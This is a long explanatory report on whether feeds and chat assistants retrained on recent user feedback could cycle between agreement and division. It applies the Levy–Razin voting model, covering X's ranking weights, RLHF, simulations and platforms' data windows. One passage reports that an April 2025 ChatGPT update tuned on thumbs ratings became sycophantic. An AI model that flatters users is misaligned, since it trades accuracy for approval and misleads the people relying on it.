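# Whether recommenders and chat assistants tuned on user feedback produce polarization cycles

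## What counts as polarization, consensus and a cycle

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a person sees, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions in conversation. Developers train both on feedback, much of it from users, and researchers have spent a decade asking whether such systems drive people apart. A narrower question is whether they could produce polarization that comes and goes. The idea comes from an economic model of elections in *Political Social Learning* (Levy and Razin, 2025), in which voters who remember only the recent past push two parties through repeating phases of agreement and division. No published study appears to apply that model to recommenders or assistants, so the parallel is a hypothesis, but researchers can check its premises one at a time.

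Suppose an operator retrains a video feed every week on the last month's clicks. Two news channels supply the feed. One likes to make explainers, the other likes to make angry commentary, and both want viewers. When both kinds of video are available, viewers click more on explainers, so the feed promotes explainers and the second channel starts making them too. A month later, the last commentary video drops out of the training data. The data now covers only explainers, so the second channel may be able to return to commentary without losing its place in the ranking. If it does, viewers again click less on commentary, the feed learns this from the new clicks, and the second channel goes back to explainers. Does this cycle repeat indefinitely, or does something stop it?

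The month of clicks is the feed's memory window, meaning the most recent periods, which are the only ones whose data a learner uses. The two channels are suppliers, meaning whoever decides what to offer users. Suppliers are parties in the voting model, and in the AI case they may be content creators, platforms or model developers. Any step of the story could fail in practice. For instance, a platform may keep older data, or it may deliberately show a little commentary to keep learning about it, which is called exploration.

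### How a feed ranks its items

A recommender predicts how a user will respond to each item it could show, uses the predictions to score the items, and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) write the score as a function s(u, i, c), the expected value of recommending item i to user u in context c, such as the time of day or the user's device. Engineers fit this function to logs of many users' past behavior.

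X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually detailed example because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline and describes four stages. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user does and doesn't follow. Machine-learning models predict how the user will engage with each post. Filters, which run both before and after the ranking, remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that look unsafe. The last stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

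Posts are ranked by a weighted sum, S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, in which each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction and each w is the value the company puts on it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives weights from the 2023 release of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose a question about a bus route has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like. Its score is 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. A photograph of a sunset with chances of 0.5%, 5% and 40% scores about 0.32, so it ranks just below the bus question. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the value of a reply to 5.0. With the other two weights unchanged, the bus question falls to 0.16 and the sunset to about 0.28, so the sunset now ranks higher even though no user has changed. X (2026) also gives negative weights to predicted hostile reactions, such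 as blocking or reporting an author.

A change in a feed may come from the users, from the company's weights or from both, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the live code depended on a model, service, list or setting that the company had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs change the data on which its developer next trains it. For example, users can react only to what a feed shows them, and their reactions become the data for the next round of training.

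### How ratings tune an assistant

A chat assistant starts as a language model trained to continue text. Developers then tune it on human judgements, most famously by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces this method to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained Atari-playing and robotic agents from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, and to Ouyang and colleagues, who applied it to language models in 2022.

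The developer first trains the assistant on demonstrations of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns any answer a numerical reward. The usual formula, as in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), sets the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant to make high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps it close to the model it started from.

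*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an offline form of tuning on feedback, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from an online form, in which the developer collects new comparisons along the way. Tuning once on a fixed set creates no feedback loop, but gathering fresh ratings of each new version does, even if months pass between versions.

### Engagement and approval

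An engagement signal is behaviour that a system logs as feedback, such as a click, time spent watching, a reply or a share. An approval signal is an explicit judgement, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Engagement signals are far more plentiful. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) leaves ratings out of its simulations of shopping and music streaming partly because people do not always rate what they consume, while platforms record their behaviour continuously.

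Recommenders and chat assistants can each use both engagement and approval. X's model predicts whether a user will mark a post "not interested", which is a judgement, as well as engagement. OpenAI tests new versions of ChatGPT on a small share of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In an April 2025 update, it also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward. OpenAI later conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

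The two signals can also conflict on the same content. Li and Gao cite an audit by Milli and colleagues, who found that X's timeline amplifies divisive posts that users say they do not want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compares how young adults engaged with different types of news source with how they allocated coins among those types when asked what they wanted. A feed trained on clicks and one trained on coin allocations could therefore learn opposite preferences from the same audience, so a claim that feedback produces a cycle needs to specify the kind of feedback.

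### Four things that people call polarization

In Levy and Razin's voting model, each of two parties chooses between two policies. The parties are polarized in a given election if their platforms differ, and in consensus if their platforms match. A polarization phase is a run of polarized elections, and a consensus phase is a run of consensus elections. The definitions don't cover how voters feel about each other, and parties in consensus can both settle on the worse policy.

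Elsewhere, "polarization" usually describes the public. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the separation of audiences into distinct and often opposing camps with little middle ground. This is polarization of opinion. In affective polarization, supporters of each side come to dislike the other side more, whether or not their views on issues such as taxes or schools have changed.

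Many writers also use "polarization" to mean that different users see different things. This describes exposure, which Wang and colleagues stress is distinct from what a person likes. It also differs from a general tilt, where the feed shifts in the same direction for everyone. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one and found such a tilt, as the algorithm amplified right-leaning posts for users of every leaning. By contrast, the algorithm raised the share of toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning users and had no significant effect on that share for right-leaning users.

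These four can change separately. In an older paper, *Does Polarization of Opinions Lead to Polarization of Platforms?*, Levy and Razin modeled voters whose opinions polarize because they overlook the overlap between their sources, and found that such voters can make party platforms less polarized. Exposure can also change without a measurable effect on opinion. In an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, one of the studies Li and Gao review, reducing like-minded content on Facebook did not measurably change users' attitudes.

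Personalization also complicates the analogy. A party in the model offers one platform to the whole electorate, whereas a recommender can give each user a different feed. If one app shows left-wing posts to left-wing users and right-wing posts to right-wing users, exposure differs sharply between the two groups, but competing suppliers may not have diverged. Conversely, if two video apps each promoted a different format to all their users, the suppliers would be polarized even though the users of each app saw much the same thing.

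Most studies of AI systems measure exposure, opinion or dislike. They are relevant to the public debate, but a finding that users' opinions drifted apart on some platform neither confirms nor refutes a cycle in what suppliers offer. Testing for that cycle directly would require following competing suppliers over time, for instance by asking two assistants the same questions every month and scoring how far their answers differ. The researcher would also need to decide in advance how large a difference counts as polarization, because two assistants rarely answer in exactly the same words. Levy and Razin avoid this problem by allowing only two policies.

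### What makes an alternation a cycle

In this report, a cycle is a repeated alternation between consensus and polarization with a cause inside the system. Each phase must create the conditions that end it. In the Levy–Razin model, when the parties agree, voters have nothing to compare, which lets the parties separate. Once they separate, voters can compare them again. The phases can differ in length. A cycle caused by the loss of old data from the memory window is called a forgetting cycle. Other internal causes are conceivable, such as users tiring of what they have seen most.

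One-way drift is the easiest pattern to mistake for part of a cycle. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated shoppers and music listeners who sometimes followed recommendations and sometimes chose for themselves, and retrained the recommender at the end of each period. When they compared final results across runs, heavier use of recommendations appeared to make individual consumption more varied. But when they held the rate of use fixed, each person's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender they tried. Nothing in that result suggests that variety would later recover, but half of a slow cycle would look the same, so distinguishing drift from a cycle would require a longer record.

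Lasting division has its own simple mechanism. De Pasquale and colleagues give each user an opinion x between 0 and 1 and let the feed show content r at whichever extreme is nearer. The opinion then moves by the rule

x(t+1) = (1 − α)·x(t) + α·r(t),

where α measures the influence of the feed. With α at 0.1, two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 stand at about 0.945 and 0.055 after twenty rounds, and they keep moving outwards. This is a toy model of opinion, and its makers concede that people also engage with content that enrages them. It does show that a feedback loop can divide people without ever bringing them back. Short memory does not guarantee a return either: Eguia and Hu (2023) model voters for whom memory is costly, and there both the electorate and the parties end up polarized.

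Random swings can look more like a cycle, but they aren't one, because no phase causes the next. If the feed in the toy model shows random content one time in five, opinions stop short of the extremes and fluctuate. They rise and fall repeatedly, and the cause is internal, since the feed itself draws the random items. But a rise in a user's opinion does not bring about a later fall into the opposite camp.

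Outside events are harder to rule out. An election, a war or a change in X's ranking weights could make suppliers diverge and later let them converge. Levy and Razin allow for such shocks in their model, where a large one can end a phase abruptly, so finding an event does not disprove an internal cause. The test is whether the alternation would continue if the events stopped.

### Three invented cases

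Suppose two publishers on a news feed offer much the same coverage until one spring, when they split into rival styles. Five years later they are still apart. The feedback loop may well have caused the split, and the split may do harm, but it happened once and nothing has reversed it, so it counts as lasting division rather than a cycle.

On another feed, the publishers diverge in the weeks before every national election and converge again afterwards. The timing comes from the electoral calendar, though on a chart the pattern might look more regular than anything in the Levy–Razin model. If parliament postpones an election and the publishers do not diverge that year, the cause was outside the feed, and the pattern is not a cycle in the sense used here.

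Suppose two assistants from competing companies both retrain on recent user ratings. For some months they give nearly identical advice. Then one becomes blunt and the other soothing. Later both settle on the same manner again, then diverge again. Neither company has changed its instructions, its raters or its underlying model, and no news event coincides with these changes. Only this case qualifies as a cycle. Establishing whether it is a forgetting cycle would require varying the memory window. If forgetting is the cause, assistants that keep old ratings for longer should also agree for longer before they diverge.

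## How short memory produces cycles in the Levy–Razin voting model

Agreement between suppliers can cause its own end only if it removes the knowledge that led to it. In the Levy–Razin model, that knowledge is voters' ability to compare the two policies. One numerical example is enough to show how voters lose and regain this ability.

### Two parties, two policies and a short memory

In every period a country has one of two policies in force, l or r. One might be light regulation of banks and the other strict regulation. Policy l brings everyone an average benefit of β*_l and policy r brings β*_r. Voters observe this benefit only with a random shock on top:

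y = β*_l + ε when l is in force, and y = β*_r + ε when r is in force.

The shock ε, which has mean zero and standard deviation σ, represents everything else that affects the economy, such as a bad harvest or a war abroad. In Levy and Razin's numerical example, l is worth 3.5 and r is worth 2.5, so l is the better policy. Voters don't know these values and initially believe that each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6, so their best guess for both is 3.

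Party L wants policy l and party R wants policy r, whatever the merits. A party receives a payoff of 1 if its favourite policy takes effect and 0 if the other one does. The winning party also receives an office rent, α, which represents the prestige and other rewards of governing.

All voters want a high y, but other things also sway them, such as a candidate's personality. Levy and Razin model these other influences as a random bias φ towards party L, uniformly distributed between −1/(2ζ) and 1/(2ζ). When ζ is high, the vote is more predictable because the bias stays small and people vote on what they believe about the policies. D is the amount by which voters believe the value of l exceeds the value of r. If each party offers its favourite policy, L wins with probability 1/2 + ζD, capped at 1. If both offer the same policy, each wins with probability 1/2.

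At each election, voters remember the policy in force in each of the last K periods and the outcome that followed. They interpret this record correctly using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Two further assumptions prevent older evidence from affecting their beliefs. Voters return to the same starting belief every period and revise it using only the K outcomes they remember, so the conclusions of earlier electorates do not carry over. They also take the remembered policies as given, without considering why the parties chose them.

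Voters' failure to ask why parties offered their past policies matters as much as the short window. Suppose a voter remembers five periods in which both parties offered l. She could reason that party R dislikes l and would not have offered it unless earlier voters had strong evidence in its favour. The parties' agreement would then preserve the lost evidence, and the cycle might never start. Levy and Razin deliberately rule this inference out. The cycles do not require a sharp cutoff at K periods, since they also appear when voters remember everything but give old periods a weight that falls fast enough.

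### When a party prefers to diverge

The parties choose their platforms at the same time and look no further than the coming election. Suppose voters lean towards l, so that D is positive. Party L offers l, which is both its favourite and the popular choice. Party R can match that offer. In that case l comes into force whoever wins, and all R can gain is office, half the time, for an expected payoff of α/2. Or R can diverge and offer r. It then wins with probability 1/2 − ζD, and a win brings both office and its favourite policy, worth 1 + α together. Party R therefore diverges when

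(1/2 − ζD)(1 + α) > α/2.

Multiplying out the left side gives 1/2 + α/2 − ζD(1 + α). The two α/2 terms cancel, and what remains is

D < 1/(2ζ(1 + α)).

The expression on the right is the polarization threshold, ρ. If voters lean towards r instead, the same calculation applies to party L. So the parties polarize when the believed gap in either direction is smaller than ρ and agree when it is larger.

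In the example, ζ and α are both 0.5, so ρ is 2/3. If the believed gap is 0.5, party R has a 25% chance of winning on r. Its expected payoff is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 from diverging and 0.25 from matching, so it diverges. If the believed gap is 1, R has no chance of winning on r, so it matches. At a gap of exactly 2/3, its chance of winning on r is one in six, and both options have the same expected payoff.

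This calculation does not depend on the truth about the policies, so a confident but mistaken belief constrains the parties as much as knowledge does. Raising α or ζ lowers ρ and makes agreement easier.

### Unlimited memory ends in agreement

Levy and Razin assume that the true gap between the policies exceeds ρ, so fully informed voters would force the parties to agree. In their benchmark case, voters never forget, and the polity reaches lasting consensus on a single policy with probability one (Proposition 1).

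The argument is by contradiction. If a Bayesian learner never discards data, its beliefs eventually settle. Suppose voters' beliefs settled on a gap smaller than ρ. The parties would then diverge at every election. Each would win fairly often, because a party with almost no chance would do better by matching its rival. Voters would therefore keep seeing results from both policies and would learn the true gap. But the true gap is larger than ρ, so the parties could not have kept diverging.

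Voters who never forget can reach a lasting consensus on the worse policy. Suppose bad luck in the early years convinces them that l delivers only 1, while r has delivered its usual 2.5. Both parties then offer r, so voters get no new evidence about l and never correct their mistake. Voters with short memories would eventually forget this false lesson, along with the true ones.

### What voters know after seeing one policy

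With a finite window, the outcome depends on how voters' beliefs after seeing one policy compare with their beliefs after seeing both. Levy and Razin state the required condition as their Assumption 1:

max{ |β*_l − E[β_r | β*_l]|, |β*_r − E[β_l | β*_r]| } < ρ < β*_l − β*_r.

E[β_r | β*_l] is the value voters expect from r when they know exactly what l delivers and remember nothing about r. The condition requires that voters who know only one policy see too little difference to discipline the parties (the left half) and that voters who know both see enough (the right half).

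The example satisfies both. Voters who know only that l delivers 3.5 still expect 3 from r, so they believe the gap is 0.5. Voters who know only that r delivers 2.5 expect 3 from l, so they also believe the gap is 0.5. Voters who know both policies see the true gap of 1. ρ is 2/3, which lies between 0.5 and 1.

Proposition 2 covers the case in which shocks are vanishingly small, so that one look at a policy reveals its value. If Assumption 1 holds and K is at least 2, the polity cycles forever. Each consensus phase lasts exactly K periods and both parties offer the better policy throughout. Each polarization phase lasts until party R wins an election. Its average length is

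1 / (1 − [1/2 + ζ(β*_l − E[β_r | β*_l])]).

The expression in square brackets is L's chance of winning a polarized election, which is 75% in the example. R wins one such election in four, so the average polarization phase lasts four periods.

### One full cycle

Suppose K = 5 and party R wins in period 0 and implements r. Voters see r deliver 2.5 and still remember l delivering 3.5, so they correctly believe that l delivers 1 more. Party R cannot win with r again, so it offers l. The same holds at every election up to period 5, because voters remember period 0 until then.

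At the election in period 6, voters remember periods 1 to 5, when l was always in force. They know what l delivers but must rely on their starting guess of 3 for r. The believed gap drops from 1 to 0.5, although neither policy has changed. Party R now has a 25% chance of winning with r, so it proposes r.

Suppose L wins in periods 6, 7 and 8. Voters already remember only periods of l, so they learn nothing new and R keeps offering r. In period 9 R wins. Voters see an outcome of 2.5, compare it with the 3.5 they remember, and want l back. Both parties offer l from period 10 to period 14. By period 15, period 9 has dropped out of the memory window and R offers r again.

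Polarization ends because the worse policy gets a trial, not because the parties tire of polarization or voters become more moderate. If L had kept winning after period 8, the parties would have stayed apart. The worse policy is in force for one period in each cycle, or one period in nine on average when K is 5. A long polarization phase is in this sense good for voters, since they have the better policy in every period of it except the last.

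When the parties cycle between consensus and polarization, the window length K affects only how long consensus lasts. Doubling K from 5 to 10 doubles the consensus phase and leaves the average polarization phase at four periods. With K = 1 there is no cycle, because voters remember only one period and can never compare two policies. They always believe the gap is 0.5, so the parties stay polarized forever. With unlimited memory, the parties eventually reach lasting agreement.

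### How demanding the condition is

Assumption 1 is restrictive in the worked example. It requires that a voter who has forgotten r find l unremarkable when she judges it on its own. With a starting guess of 3 and a threshold of 2/3, the better policy must therefore be worth between about 2.33 and 3.67. If both values are drawn at random from the range 0 to 6, the cycle appears for about 22% of the pairs that are at least 2/3 apart. Closer pairs are left out because even informed voters would not force agreement on them.

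The other 78% behave differently. If l is worth 5, voters who have forgotten r still expect it to be much worse, and the parties keep offering l permanently. If both policies are poor, say with l worth 2 and r worth 0.5, voters expect 3 from the policy they have forgotten after K periods of l, so both parties switch to r. Voters discover that r is terrible, and both parties return to l for another K periods. Forgetting causes perpetual alternation here too, but the parties never disagree. Levy and Razin classify this as perpetual consensus in their online appendix, and anyone looking for forgetting cycles in real data would need to distinguish it from alternation in which the parties do disagree.

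The appendix also shows that Assumption 1 is sufficient but not necessary for the cycle. If l is worth 3.5 and r is worth 1, voters who knew only r would see a large gap, which violates the assumption. The cycle still occurs because voters on this path never know only r.

Levy and Razin answer the objection that cycles need special values by constructing a starting belief they call scale-free. Under this belief, voters have almost no idea how high outcomes can go in general, and they learn nothing about the difference between the two policies from the level of one. A voter who sees l deliver 3.5 concludes that policies in this area deliver about 3.5 and expects roughly the same from r. The believed gap is then close to zero whatever l delivers, and the cycle appears for almost every pair whose true gap exceeds ρ.

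Which starting belief is realistic depends on the subject. Someone who has lived for decades under one system of health insurance may well not know whether it is good. But voters can look abroad, and Levy and Razin point out that countries learned from one another during the Covid-19 pandemic and that American states routinely do the same. This gives voters evidence about the option they no longer remember. In a retrained feed, the starting belief corresponds to the system's prediction for kinds of content that have dropped out of its data, and nothing guarantees that this prediction will be "about the same".

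### What random shocks change

Real outcomes are noisy, so voters can seldom learn the value of r from a single period. If σ is 1.2 and the window holds four outcomes of l and one of r, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.3, which is larger than the true gap of 1. Voters may need several changes of government before they form a firm view, and that view may be wrong.

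Levy and Razin prove in Proposition 3 that the cycles persist with noise. If Assumption 1 holds and K is large enough, the long-run shares of time in consensus and in polarization both stay above a positive minimum that does not depend on the amount of noise. They do not give a figure for how large K must be. They also prove that with noise there is always some chance that the parties agree on the worse policy.

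To put sizes on these effects, they simulated the example 20,000 times for each combination of K and σ, with a random starting history and a hundred periods per run. The accepted manuscript reports these averages:

| K | σ | Periods in consensus | Consensus periods on the better policy | All periods with the better policy in force | Average length of a consensus phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 73.78% | 100.00% | 80.22% | 4.69 |
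| 5 | 1.2 | 59.12% | 88.88% | 57.51% | 4.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 61.71% | 72.08% | 48.25% | 3.98 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 83.96% | 100.00% | 87.76% | 9.22 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 64.95% | 93.11% | 65.34% | 7.43 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 63.08% | 77.51% | 53.14% | 6.08 |

Noise shortens the consensus phases and makes them less reliable. At the highest noise level and K = 5, more than a quarter of all agreement is on the wrong policy. Longer memory helps at every noise level. However, the share of time in consensus does not fall steadily as noise rises. For K = 5, it is slightly higher at σ = 2.5 than at σ = 1.2, perhaps because large shocks can make voters confident without good reason.

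### A mismatch between the formula and the simulations

With σ at 0.2, the simulations should come close to Proposition 2. The consensus phases are about as long as predicted, at 4.69 periods for K = 5 and 9.22 for K = 10, but the share of time spent in consensus is well above the prediction. For K = 5, five periods of consensus followed by an average of four periods of polarization would put the parties in consensus 5/9 of the time, or about 56%, but the manuscript's figure is 73.78%. For K = 10, the formula implies 71% and the manuscript's figure is 83.96%. The better policy should be in force about 89% of the time for K = 5 and 93% for K = 10, but the figures in the table are 80.22% and 87.76%.

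Each figure averages 20,000 runs, so chance cannot explain this. Shocks of this size rarely push the believed gap across the threshold, and the random starting histories could add only one or two percentage points to the share of consensus.

The discrepancy seems to come from who wins the polarized elections. At K = 5 and low noise, the better policy is in force in 80.22% of periods. Consensus accounts for 73.78 points of that, leaving 6.44 points for the polarized periods, which make up 26.22% of all periods. Party L therefore won only about a quarter of the polarized elections, whereas the formula implies three quarters. If the simulation had swapped the two parties' chances of winning, polarization phases would last 4/3 periods on average and consensus would take up 79% of the time, much nearer the reported figure.

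A swap would not explain everything. In the noisiest case with K = 5, the same subtraction gives L about a tenth of the polarized elections, but in this example each party has at least a one-in-six chance of winning while the two diverge. The cause might also be how the table counts periods. The replication package, *Code for: Political social-learning* (Levy and Razin, 2025), contains the program that produced the table, and rerunning it with the election odds written out would probably settle the question.

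The proof of Proposition 2 does not depend on the simulations, so the cycle's existence is not in doubt, but the share of time the parties spend apart is less certain. In the low-noise example with K = 5, they are apart 44% of the time according to the formula and 26% according to the table. Anyone using the model to predict how often two competing feeds would differ should check the code before relying on either figure.

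### Looser versions of the model

Several of the assumptions look like simplifications for convenience, and Levy and Razin discuss what happens without them. The restriction to two policies is the most important for comparisons with content or chat answers, which can differ by degrees. Suppose a policy can be any number p between 0 and 1, with an average outcome of (1 − p)β*_l + pβ*_r. Voters who remember one outcome under each of two platforms can compare them:

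Δy = (p_L − p_R)(β*_r − β*_l) + Δε.

As the platforms get closer, the part of the difference that carries information shrinks, while the noise stays the same size. The estimate of the true gap has a standard error ten times as large when the platforms are 0.1 apart as when they are 1 apart. In this version, the parties may always differ a little, and the cycle runs between periods of small and large differences. It also requires less extreme forgetting, because voters already get little information when the parties nearly agree.

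Levy and Razin also consider voters who stop observing outcomes when the parties agree. After K periods of consensus, these voters remember nothing about either policy and expect the same from both. This lets the parties diverge, so the cycle continues.

Foresight is a more serious threat to the cycle. In the worked example, voters who have forgotten r expect to lose 0.5 by trying it for one period, but they would learn which policy is better. If they care only slightly about the future, they still prefer l and the cycle continues. If they care a great deal, they may want to try r deliberately. Both parties might then offer r, and the polity would move from one consensus to another without polarizing. The original cycle therefore depends on voters learning how the policies compare by accident rather than by deliberate experiment.

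### The American record

Levy and Razin motivate their model with polarization in the United States. By their account, congressional voting records show high polarization at the start of the twentieth century, a decline in the 1930s, low levels until the late 1970s and a rise since then. They also cite the Manifesto Project, which scores party programmes on policy scales. In its data, Democrats and Republicans were close on market regulation from the 1980s to the early 2000s and further apart before and after.

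The two series conflict, since Congress was polarizing during the same decades in which the manifestos show relative consensus on regulation. This need not count against the model, because parties could go through separate cycles on separate issues. But a researcher with enough issues to choose from could almost always find one that appears to cycle.

Looking further back adds few cases. The abstract of a Harvard talk on how polarization ends, the Ash Center's *APSS*, identifies two earlier periods of profound polarization, from 1790 to 1824 and from 1860 to 1928. Including the present one, that makes three polarized periods and two endings in more than two centuries. Both endings brought new party systems, whereas in the model the same two parties, with the same two favourites, continue indefinitely. Stanford Magazine's *What American History Can Teach Us* treats partisan voting in Congress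 as the historical norm and the one period of extensive overlap between the parties, from shortly before the Second World War to the mid-1970s, as an exception.

*Polarization lost* (2022) finds that the parties in Congress drew closer in the 1920s more because new members replaced old ones than because sitting members changed their positions. It also finds that farm and tariff policy gave members early chances to cooperate across party lines. Replacement is compatible with the model, because a party can change its platform by choosing different candidates. Coalitions over farming have less to do with the model's explanation, in which voters try both policies and learn which one works.

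The greatest difficulty is timing. In the low-noise model, a consensus phase lasts exactly as long as voters' memory, and in the simulations noise makes it shorter. The American consensus lasted about forty years, or ten presidential terms, so voters would need to remember at least that far back. Yet Levy and Razin justify short memory with research on voters who, in a phrase they quote from the economist Sam Peltzman, "myopically ignore any information beyond the recent past". The polarized periods don't fit the low-noise model either. In that model, a single turn in office for the other side is enough to end polarization, but the division that began in 1860 continued after Democrats won the presidency in 1884, 1892, 1912 and 1916. Very noisy outcomes could explain why the division lasted so long, but they would make the forty-year consensus harder to explain.

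Differences between generations could produce slower cycles. In a companion paper, *The dynamics of cohort effect in politics*, people who come of age during consensus know less about which policies work, and disagree more once shocks arrive, than people who come of age amid polarization and changes of government. The paper presents survey evidence, which it describes as suggestive, that the spread of opinion differs between cohorts. A memory that lasts for an adult lifetime would fit the forty-year consensus much better than the myopic voter's short memory does.

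Financial regulation may be the most natural illustration of forgetting. Levy and Razin cite the economist Raghuram Rajan, who predicted in 2009 that political pressure to relax banks' capital requirements would become enormous once memories of the financial crisis faded. But a cycle between strict and lax rules need not be a cycle in polarization, because both parties could move together. The American data make the model plausible and give it something to explain, but they contain too few repetitions to show that polarization recurs for an internal reason, let alone that the reason is forgetting.

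### Other models with limited memory

Limited memory does not produce cycles by itself, and the outcome depends heavily on what voters forget. In the Levy–Razin model, they always forget the oldest period, whatever it contained. Voters in Eguia and Hu's model instead choose which information to keep, and they end up permanently divided. Each voter's memory has a fixed number of internal states, and the voter decides in advance how new evidence will move it from one state to another. Voters can therefore see the same evidence and still disagree permanently, because they have stored different things. In the basic Levy–Razin model, all voters share the same memory and only the parties diverge.

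Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2014) come closer to a forgetting cycle with a model of conflict between two groups that have limited knowledge of their shared past. As Levy and Razin summarize it, after a long enough conflict, the groups realize that it may have started by mistake and cooperate again. They do so because they consider what caused the history they see, which Levy and Razin's voters never do. The same short record of events can therefore restore agreement or undermine it, depending on whether people think about why those events happened.

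Politics can also alternate without forgetting. In earlier work with Alwyn Young, Levy and Razin modelled two groups, one with an oversimplified view of how policy works. The groups interpret the same results differently, so the longer one governs, the more intensely the other wants to replace it, and power passes back and forth. Marco Battaglini and Stephen Coate (2008) describe legislatures that run up debt in some periods and act responsibly in others, depending on what the current majority expects of its successors.

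The Levy–Razin model predicts that when outcomes are nearly free of noise, one extra period of memory will lengthen each consensus phase by one period and leave the average length of a polarization phase unchanged. This prediction can help to distinguish forgetting from these other causes. The debt cycles, for example, have no mechanism that ties the length of a phase to how far back anyone remembers.

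## What recommenders and chat assistants forget

Carrying the Levy–Razin model over to AI systems takes four premises:

1. The learner forgets. Its judgements rest on recent data, and older data eventually loses its influence.
2. Agreement among suppliers removes comparisons from the learner's data. When everyone offers the same thing, new data contains nothing about the alternative.
3. Suppliers have opposed aims, and they diverge when the learner cannot tell the options apart.
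4. Divergence restores the comparison, and the option that does better by the learner's measure wins.

If all four hold, suppliers agree until the learner has lost the evidence that made them agree, then disagree until the learner has new evidence. If any of the four fails, the system may still drift, split or fluctuate, but not because of a forgetting cycle.

The learner could be the system, which a developer retrains on recent feedback, or the users, who choose among competing services and remember only their recent experience.

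| Role in the voting model | System as forgetful learner | Users as forgetful choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | A ranking model or reward model trained on recent feedback | People who choose between apps or assistants |
| Party | Creators who compete for places in a feed; no obvious counterpart for an assistant | Platforms or model developers |
| Policy | A type of content or a style of answer | A way of ranking content or answering questions |
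| Outcome | Logged clicks or ratings | How well the service worked for the user |

The first reading suits feeds better than assistants, because one company normally produces all of an assistant's answers. The second suits both, but it makes premise 1 a claim about human memory. Someone who has used one assistant for a year may well have forgotten what its rival was like, but they can open the rival and check, which a voter can't do with a government. Engineering practice is evidence only about the first reading.

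### How far back recommenders look

Engineers at large platforms discard old data, often on purpose. YouTube Music trains on a 28-day window of data. *Breaking the Loop* (2026) compares ways of getting newer and less familiar music into its recommendations, and describes giving extra weight to the latest days of that window. A new release has less than a week of data, so months-old favourites outweigh it if every day counts equally.

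*Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes a model built by Shopify, whose software runs online shops, to predict a shopper's next step from past ones. Its engineers drop clicks after 30 days and carts, favourites and checkouts after 90, but they keep purchases of any age. They found that old clicks dominated the raw histories and no longer reflected what buyers wanted. So even one model may not have a single memory window K. Evidence that two products differ in clicks would disappear from these histories after about a month, while evidence that they differ in sales would stay.

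Other platforms train a model once on a long stretch of data and then keep updating the same weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes this as the general pattern in industrial recommendation and advertising. LinkedIn first trained its existing feed-ranking model on three weeks of data and then updated it every day, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). Pinterest loads the last saved weights of a model behind its advertising each day and trains them on newly arrived data, according to *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025). The Chinese video company Kuaishou trains its live-stream advertising model continually on small batches of streaming logs, according to *TAGR* (2026). Yandex Music, a streaming service, sends out new weights every ten minutes, and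 *Sona Technical Report* (2026) reports a median delay of 45 minutes between a listening event and a live model that has learned from it.

Frequent retraining does not show that old data has lost its value. The delivery company Wolt retrains a ranking model every day in each of 30 countries, yet *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) finds no clear trend in the model's performance over roughly the first 28 days after training. Wolt retrains daily because new shops keep joining, and the model has learned nothing about shops missing from its training data.

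Ad-ranking models seem to go out of date faster. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) froze an ad-ranking model and tested it on later days. Its advantage over the production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. The new design led by 0.81% in their main offline comparison. A lead of that size would disappear in about 16 days if it shrank at the same rate, though they tested gaps of only up to four days. They now fine-tune the model every day on the last three days of clicks.

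The same test separates two kinds of memory, the user's history and the model's weights. The model reads the history, up to 8,192 events in both this ad ranker and the Yandex system, when it makes a prediction, and the weights determine what it infers from those events. Ploshkin and colleagues kept the histories up to date throughout, and the frozen model still performed worse. But a long history could also preserve a comparison that the weights have lost. If the feed now offers only explainers but the history still contains a user's reactions to angry commentary from eight months ago, the model could compare the two, provided it has learned to use such old reactions.

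### Why engineers choose to forget

The best amount of recent history to train a recommender on varies widely between products. In *Beyond Static Calibration*, Lin, Mansoury and colleagues (2024) trained recommenders on longer and longer stretches of each user's most recent behaviour. They measured calibration, or how closely the mix of categories in the recommendations matches the mix in the user's own preferences. For 1,411 users of a short-video app, calibration and accuracy were both best with five days of data. For 865 readers on the book site Goodreads, calibration was best with three and a half years, and accuracy kept rising as more history was added. Both samples consisted of unusually active users, so the exact figures may not generalise. Still, short-video apps look like a much better place to search for a forgetting cycle than book sites.

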